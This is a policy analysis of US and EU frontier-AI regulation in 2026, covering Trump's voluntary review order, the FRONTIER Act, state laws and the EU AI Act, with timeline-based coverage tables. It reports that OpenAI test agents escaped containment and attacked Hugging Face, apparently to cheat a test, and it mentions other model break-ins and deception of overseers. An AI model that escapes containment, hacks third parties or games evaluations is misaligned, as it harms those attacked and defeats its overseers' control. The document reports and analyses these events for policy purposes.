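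Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. It can then give officials early access to the model and help them choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get early access. The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, so the government could see a model somewhat earlier than was implied by press reports, which described a review before public release.

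The test measures only cyber skills. A model that is good at deceiving its overseers would probably also be good at hacking, so the agencies might well receive such models, but they would not be looking for deception.

### Why the order is voluntary

Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed the narrower text twelve days later.

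Accounts of the May draft differ on whether testing was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), relying on Politico, reports that the draft "called on" developers to make their models available, which sounds more like a request. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

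The White House defended this choice on principle, saying in a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that overseeing models would be "government overreach" with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Legal limits explain less of the choice. A president would have struggled to create a licensing system without Congress, but Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their models, and Trump's order does not require such reports.

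### What had happened by the autumn

On 3 August the White House said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not publish it or say when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that on 4 August officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The AI Now Institute also lists Google as a participant. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to submitting a model.

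Most of what is known about the framework comes from people at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies share the review, and they encouraged companies to send models as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense for cyber defence, because attackers will soon be able to use those models.

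The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would stay out because they knew too little about it. Secrecy also makes the policy easier to undo, because officials could shorten the review or stop asking for models and few people outside the participating companies would know.

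Some reviews took place before the framework was ready. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to officials before release. The May testing agreements predate the order, as EY notes, so the order is only partly responsible for this access.

### The binding letter to Anthropic

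On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

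On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days.

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip controls, not on the June order. Its legal basis was questionable. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, but it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, which has staff in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside.

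The letter probably also put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary reviews. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has a strong reason to agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". That exaggerates its legal force, but companies will take part more reliably if they believe Commerce might send another letter.

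### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped the test environment through an unknown software flaw. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the test, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that METR's investigation found about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days.

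OpenAI took about ten days to connect the attack with its own test. By the time it told Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

The June order gave the government no power to intervene. Its framework did not exist yet, and even a finished one would have covered OpenAI's test only if the company had volunteered the models while it was still evaluating them. The order does not require developers to report accidents or to let officials inspect their logs or halt a test. The failure was in cybersecurity, the one field the order was written for, so adding other risks to the order would not have helped.

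The most relevant part of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It adds nothing to existing computer-crime laws, which mainly target deliberate break-ins. Hugging Face's own chief executive said he did not think OpenAI had acted with malicious intent.

In public, the White House said only that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. OpenAI chose on its own to pause some of its training that month. Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models, so an order that dealt with such accidents could have been useful several times.

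### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step was also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as attending the meeting and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

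On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

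Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. Its members can use the powers their agencies already hold. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can sue a company that misleads consumers about safety. A group with direct access to the president could also get a decision in hours instead of weeks, if he wanted to act.

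Trump's position on AI regulation has been hard to read. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

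The two November remarks are consistent with each other if the guardrails are voluntary. The June order and the September accord fit that reading, but the letter to Anthropic does not. The letter suggests that Trump's administration will impose binding requirements on a company when officials see a specific and immediate threat, whatever the president says about regulation in general.

### Speed against binding force

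The table shows how the order's value depends on the median AI timeline, counting from December 2026. It assumes a constant arrival rate and that the order stays in force until 20 January 2029. It compares the order with a law that requires the same reviews and has the illustrative statute's lead time and repeal rate.

| Median wait | Chance that the critical period begins while the order is in force | Chance of the key developer taking part at which the order matches a bill with a 50% chance of passing | Fall in the bill's chance of passing that cancels out an order a tenth as effective as the law |
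|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 52% | 26% | 19 percentage points |
| 4 years | 31% | 75% | 7 percentage points |
| 12 years | 12% | Cannot match | 2 percentage points |

Trump could also weaken the order himself. If he did so at the rate of 0.3 a year estimated for the chip controls, the 52% in the first row would fall to 40%. Voluntary participation would reduce the 52% by more if the developer that matters has only an even chance of taking part.

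Participation may also be lowest when it would do the most good. Waiting 30 days matters little to a company releasing an ordinary product, but it matters a great deal to one whose AI is doing most of its research and which believes a competitor is a month behind. That company may also have no release planned, in which case it could keep every promise it made under the framework without ever showing the model to anyone outside the company.

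Short timelines still make the sitting administration the main target for advocacy. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will probably surpass human experts before a statute that takes three and a half years could apply. But a voluntary framework is not necessarily the best thing to ask the administration for. The letter to Anthropic showed that Commerce could bind a company within days. It also showed how badly prepared the government was, since it could not keep the models from foreigners without cutting off every American user too. That power would be more useful in 2027 or 2028 with clearer legal authority, a tested way to restrict a model, and an agreement that developers report escaped agents at once.

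The opposing worry is that a weak order uses up political attention. Once a president has announced a framework, an accord and a task force, members of Congress can tell worried voters that the problem is being handled. The last column of the table shows how far the order could lower a strong bill's chance of passing before it did more harm than good. The threshold is 19 percentage points with a two-year median and two points with a twelve-year median. A 19-point drop is hard to believe, since most such bills start with poor odds.

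So far Congress has not lost interest. Fortune (2026) reported that after the June order, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of the most advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework. The secrecy of the White House's framework gave supporters an argument for the bill. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests, as NYU Stern did, that the voluntary system could lead to fuller oversight. If so, the order would raise the chance of a law. But introducing a bill is easy, and a president who opposes "any form of robust regulation" can veto one that passes. People with long timelines therefore have good reason to press for the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill now, and to resist claims that the accord has made it unnecessary.

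## State frontier AI laws and the federal bill that would override them

Congress has never passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models or report on them, but California, New York and Illinois have. These states moved much faster than Congress usually does. Opponents would struggle to repeal the laws state by state, but Congress could override all three with one statute, and the leading federal bill is meant to do that.

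### California, New York and Illinois

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 7 January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 359 days after its introduction. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every covered company must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

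New York's RAISE Act took longer. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It applies from 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, had passed the legislature by early June 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon. It is the only one of the three that requires outside audits. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its transparency duties and New York's are substantially identical to California's. In July, Bullock already counted the Illinois act among the state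 laws, though its audits had not yet begun.

California's quick timetable leaves out earlier work on a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from that bill's introduction, California needed almost 23 months, still much less than the three and a half years assumed for the illustrative federal statute. State legislatures don't need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, as the US Senate does, and in all three states one party held both chambers and the governorship. Illinois and New York could also copy much of California's text.

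A state statute with a one-year lead time and the illustrative 3% repeal rate has coverage of 65%, 72% and 62% at median waits of two, four and twelve years. This is higher than the coverage of the illustrative executive order or federal statute at every median. But the 3% rate doesn't include the risk that Congress overrides the law. Adding a 15% chance of that each year lowers coverage to 47%, 41% and 23%, about the same as for the executive order. Being overridden by Congress is therefore probably the biggest threat to a state AI law's durability.

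### What the state laws can enforce

California can do little under its law about a company that does the minimum. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do. New York's Department of Financial Services will have some power to write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can police Californian software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

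Illinois's law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has almost none. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far, and New York's law does not apply yet. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That sounds more like a claim under ordinary liability law than one under SB 53, which has no general duty to keep adequate safeguards. Under SB 53, the state would have to show something narrower, such as that OpenAI broke its own published framework or reported the incident too late. A claim based on general law could survive preemption by the leading federal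 bill even if SB 53 did not, because the bill spares laws that apply to everyone and do not target AI developers.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

Opponents of state AI regulation first tried to override it through Congress. In 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate struck from a budget bill on 1 July (Hung, 2026). In November they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, despite a backlash from Republican governors, and failed again.

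Trump then turned to a quick policy, an executive order. "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", signed on 11 December 2025, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one put pressure on the states. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue them, and told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable laws and withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund.

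A leaked draft of Trump's executive order, published as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, criticized SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The signed order named only Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In March 2026, the newsletter still described California's and New York's frontier laws as the most likely first targets.

The order has achieved little against those laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after it, and Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 within six months. By June the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Some Republican state lawmakers were also continuing with their own AI bills. The order may have discouraged a few bills before they became public, but it did not stop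 the ones people most expected it to affect.

WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, concluded that preempting state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise, and by then two members of Congress had already written one.

### Three federal drafts

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, who is also behind the bill to put CAISI into law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Few people liked the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, the conservative Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), and a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did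 too little about advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

The two sponsors rewrote the parts on frontier developers and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In October Politico published a third text, which Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices.

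| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | CAISI licenses them; they audit large developers twice a year | A new Commerce under secretary licenses them; they report on the largest developers at least every six months | They register with Commerce but need no licence and meet no set standards |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Auditors refer imminent risks to the attorney general | The commerce secretary can suspend the model at once | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
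| Later rulemaking | Broad | Narrower, with annual reviews of the minimum requirements | None on standards for evaluators or on what counts as safe |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Much the same as FRONTIER, and states could not suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds |

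Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet, mainly because it would let Commerce write detailed rules for audits and published frameworks. But its preemption was so broad that Bullock judged the draft harmful overall. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how courts would read it. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption. The sponsors then narrowed it to three subjects. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also supports the bill, Bullock called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

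The sponsors also removed a time limit. Under the June draft, both preemption and the federal transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The sponsors had written that AI policy can only be "built to last" if both parties write it, but these core provisions would have expired in 2029 or soon after. FRONTIER has no sunset clause for preemption or the federal duties.

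The federal duties are far more useful without the sunset. Suppose licensed audits start 18 months after enactment under both versions. If the median time from enactment to the critical period is two, four or twelve years, the chance that the period begins while the June draft's audits are running is 24%, 18% or 8%, respectively. For FRONTIER, with a 3% repeal rate, the chance is 55%, 66% or 60%. But the preemption lasts as long as the duties do, so a state that wanted stronger rules would need a new act of Congress.

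### FRONTIER's power to suspend a model

FRONTIER's most important provision for a short critical period has no delayed start. If the commerce secretary preliminarily determines that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary can suspend its training, release or internal use. The order binds the company as soon as officials serve it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.

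A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can replace it with a 90-day final order, renewable on new evidence, only by making a written finding of fact. The company can demand a hearing at which the government has to justify the order. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. Each violation can cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order risks ten years in prison.

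If Congress passed the bill by mid-2027, this power would have the same high coverage as the statute behind the chip controls. It would also have the same weakness, because officials could decline to use it. The commerce secretary serves the president, and Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

The threshold is also high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's agents did nothing on that scale at Hugging Face, so a lawyer for the company could argue that a similar escape didn't meet the threshold. The secretary would have to reply that the next escape might cause that much harm.

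In exchange, FRONTIER would take away other quick powers by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June would be unenforceable if sent on those grounds. Bullock regards a proper procedure as a clear improvement on that episode, in which Anthropic had no due process. For someone who expects the critical period within two years, the exchange looks good if the new procedure is nearly as fast as the letter was, which it is as written.

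Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, users and the public, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that nothing in the text required the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

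### How long the gap would last

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, raises a problem with the bill's timing. Its president, Brad Carson, argues that the market for licensed auditors "will take years to set up", while preemption would start immediately. In the meantime, states could not enforce their rules and the federal system would not yet exist.

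Assuming a constant arrival rate, as before, the critical period has a 50% chance of starting during a two-year gap if the median timeline is two years, 29% if it is four years and 11% if it is twelve. Whether the gap would last two years depends on the duty, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a different timetable for each.

| Federal duty | When it applies after enactment | Chance the critical period begins first: 2-, 4- and 12-year medians |
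|---|---|---|
| Reports on newly released models; emergency orders | At once | None |
| Incident reports through a new federal channel | Within 180 days | 16%, 8%, 3% |
| Published frameworks and yearly compliance audits | One year | 29%, 16%, 6% |
| Assessment by licensed auditors, if Commerce loses no time | About 18 months | 40%, 23%, 8% |
| The same, if Commerce runs six months late | Two years | 50%, 29%, 11% |
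| The same, if Commerce runs 18 months late | Three years | 65%, 41%, 16% |

Carson is right about the licensed auditors. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers must hire an auditor within a year of Commerce licensing the first one with room for a client. But the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. Even if Commerce granted it on the day the rules came out, 18 months would pass before any developer had to hire an auditor. Commerce would probably be slower, because the bill requires it to publish drafts for comment, a process it never completed for Biden's reporting rule.

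The claim is too strong for everything else. Most of the three state laws' requirements would have a federal replacement within a year. The longest delay is for a judgment on whether a company's precautions are good enough, which no state yet provides. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

The word "new" in the bill might even close the gap. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court could decide that a duty dating from January 2026 is not new. King describes the clause as covering new state laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. If the sponsors mean to displace those laws, they would do better to state that in the bill and specify when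 it would happen.

How much the gap matters also depends on how good the state laws are. Suppose that nothing federal works for two years and the full system works after that, an assumption generous to ARI. Someone with a two-year median should then accept the exchange only if the federal system would do more than twice as much good as the state laws it replaces. The threshold falls to about 1.4 times as much good for a four-year median and 1.1 times for a twelve-year median. Since the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report, a federal system with competent auditors could easily do more than twice as much good. So the gap is a good reason to amend the bill, but not to defeat it. Congress could let each state duty continue until the matching federal duty applies, which would cost companies little because they already comply with California's law.

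### Weak rules that last

People with long timelines have more reason to worry about what happens after the gap. A weak federal law with permanent preemption could do harm because it is durable. It could stop states from passing stronger rules and leave Congress feeling that it had dealt with the problem.

Suppose Congress can pass a weak statute now that takes effect in a year and rules out anything better. If Congress doesn't pass it, there is a 10% chance each year that a strong statute takes effect. Ignoring repeal, the weak statute is the better choice only if it does at least 32% as much good as the strong one when the median forecast puts the critical period two years away, 44% at four years and 67% at twelve. If existing state laws already do a tenth as much good as the strong statute, and the weak one would displace them, the thresholds rise to 43%, 51% and 71%. Someone who expects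 the critical period soon should therefore accept a fairly weak law, because a better one would probably come too late, while someone who expects it in the 2030s should usually wait.

The chance of a strong law may have risen since the summer. Hashim, who edits Transformer, argues that the sponsors wrote FRONTIER when AI safety was a much less prominent political issue, and that a series of rogue AI incidents has since changed what Congress and the states might accept. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. FRONTIER requires assessments only every six months and would probably preempt the Massachusetts rule.

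The worry applies most to Anthropic's draft. It would never have allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because it would also have overridden state laws, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim calls this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. Yet the draft was stronger than FRONTIER in places. It had better provisions on companies' security, and it covered models that escape containment and automated AI research, both of which matter a great deal in the critical period.

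FRONTIER is less rigid because its standards could change without new legislation from Congress. Commerce would have to review the minimum requirements for companies' frameworks every year, and licensed auditors could change their tests as models change. King sees this flexibility as the bill's greatest virtue. A later administration could also use it to lower the requirements, and states could not make up for this with their own rules.

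The bill lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, which would weaken the law, but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover those models, so King wants Congress to allow the threshold to be lowered as well. He also notes that a company counts as very large only if it has both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that spent far more than $10 billion on research but sold nothing would therefore escape the licensed audits, even though nobody outside the company might ever see its models.

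### The sponsors' reply and Anthropic's

The sponsors' main argument for preemption is uniformity. They say companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection should not depend on where a person lives. FRONTIER also leaves states free to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set terms for their own purchases. Neither the uniformity argument nor these exceptions address the objection that a uniform standard starting in 2029 provides no protection in 2028.

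The bill's supporters have a better answer to the fear that a weak law would become entrenched. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect and "only the first step", and argues that Congress needs a bill that can pass. Bullock adds that only the federal government would have the resources to respond if AI threatened national security, so it should start building expertise now. On this view, a modest law makes a strong one easier to write and enforce later, although Congress may also weaken a law when it amends it.

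Anthropic has changed its position more than the sponsors have. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards are set*). Most safety advocates thought its own draft then fell short of that standard, and within four days the company told lawmakers that the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the wording (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

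*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints, with objections, a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that any preemption should be "scalpel-like", and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut a model down. He defended going through a court because the power to halt a model could be abused. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after Commerce's letter in June. He compared the process to how officials handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government has to take the model down first and argue afterwards.

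Cimino also gave a political reason for including any preemption, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere. This is probably true, and it explains why every serious federal proposal so far has contained some preemption.

In an early December post, reproduced in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and conceded that the preemption clause had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow down AI that improves itself.

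A federal floor would remove both problems with preemption. State laws would stay in force while Commerce built its system, and a weak federal law could not block stronger state laws. But the floor would also remove much of what persuaded Republicans such as Obernolte to support federal duties. If that halved the bill's chance of passing, a floor would be a bad trade for most people with short timelines, because they would risk losing the emergency power to keep state laws that do much less.

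### The end of this Congress

The House referred FRONTIER to two committees on the day of its introduction. By early September neither had acted on it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Congress had still not passed it when voters elected a new House and a third of the Senate on 3 November. The bill lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the committees would have to start over. Anthropic's draft was never a bill, so it can't lapse, though a sponsor could lose interest in it.

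How much the delay from starting again matters depends on AI timelines. Even if the new Congress passed FRONTIER as early as 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would not be due until late December 2027 and the published frameworks until July 2028. The largest developers would not have to hire licensed auditors until the last days of 2028 at the earliest, about three weeks before Trump leaves office. Meanwhile, California's law stays in force, and New York's begins to apply two days before the federal bill that would override it expires.

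## The EU AI Act and its moving deadlines

The EU AI Act gives companies that sell the most capable AI models in Europe legal duties that no US federal law imposes, but it took more than five years to go from first proposal to enforceable rules. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Repealing it would require a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the agreement of both the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments. The Commission has never proposed repeal. But in July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the Act, six days before that part was due to apply.

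### The dates, as first set and as changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing some of the start dates in a bill known as the digital omnibus on AI. The table uses the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

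| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| "High-risk" uses such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
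| "High-risk" AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Lawmakers wrote that chapter during the negotiations, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its duties took two years and eight months from that release to apply and another year to become enforceable, close to the lead time of the illustrative US statute. The hiring rules were in the original proposal and will have taken more than six and a half years to apply. Adding the model rules to a bill already under negotiation probably saved years.

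### Rules for models and rules for uses

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and California's law. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks they must address include loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), whereas Trump's June order covers only cyber skills.

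For the first year the Commission could not compel anyone to comply, and compliance suffered. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found in January 2026 that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their training data. Models already on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

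The omnibus did not change any of these dates. It delayed the rules on specific uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing asylum claims. Those rules protect people from unfair or faulty decisions, but most of them would do little if a company lost control of its most powerful system. The main exception covers AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

The omnibus made the Act stricter in some ways. It banned AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the model rules, sole charge of most AI systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying model.

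### The code of practice

The Act tells companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Such details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the AI Office between September 2024 and July 2025. Under the code, a company must make its first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The code also requires the company to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models before putting the model on the market.

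According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

The code took a little over nine months, while the technical standards for high-risk AI were still not ready in the summer of 2026, although the Commission had requested them in May 2023. The AI Office ran the drafting of the code, whereas the standards depended on outside committees. However, the code is a weaker instrument. The omnibus described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act. The AI Office can update the code quickly as models improve but, as with FRONTIER's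 standards, later leaders could also weaken it.

### Why the Act was easier to postpone than to repeal

Postponing part of the Act takes the same votes as repealing it. The omnibus nevertheless went from proposal to law in 250 days, almost five times as fast as the Act itself.

One reason is that if the omnibus had failed, companies would have owed new duties on 2 August without standards to follow, and many countries would have had no authority ready to check them. A failed repeal bill, by contrast, leaves everything as it was. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down in April, but the two agreed the following month, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).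 The approaching August deadline gave even supporters of the high-risk rules a reason to settle.

Supporters could also vote for a delay without giving up the law. A duty that has not started has few defenders, because no company has finished paying to comply and nobody relies on its protection yet. The omnibus softened one duty already in force, on training staff to understand AI, but its main cuts were to rules that had not taken effect.

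Late preparation is therefore a serious threat to any law that depends on preparatory work. Standards committees and national governments created the case for postponing the Act by missing their own deadlines, without anyone having to vote against it. FRONTIER's licensed audits would be vulnerable to the same kind of delay.

### What the delay costs

In the coverage formula, repeal raises *h* and postponement lengthens *L*. The next table applies the formula with August 2026 as the starting date and the 3% annual repeal rate assumed for a statute.

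| Median wait | Coverage of rules on uses such as hiring, before and after the delay | Share lost | Coverage of rules on products, before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92%, 58% | 37% | 65%, 46% | 29% |
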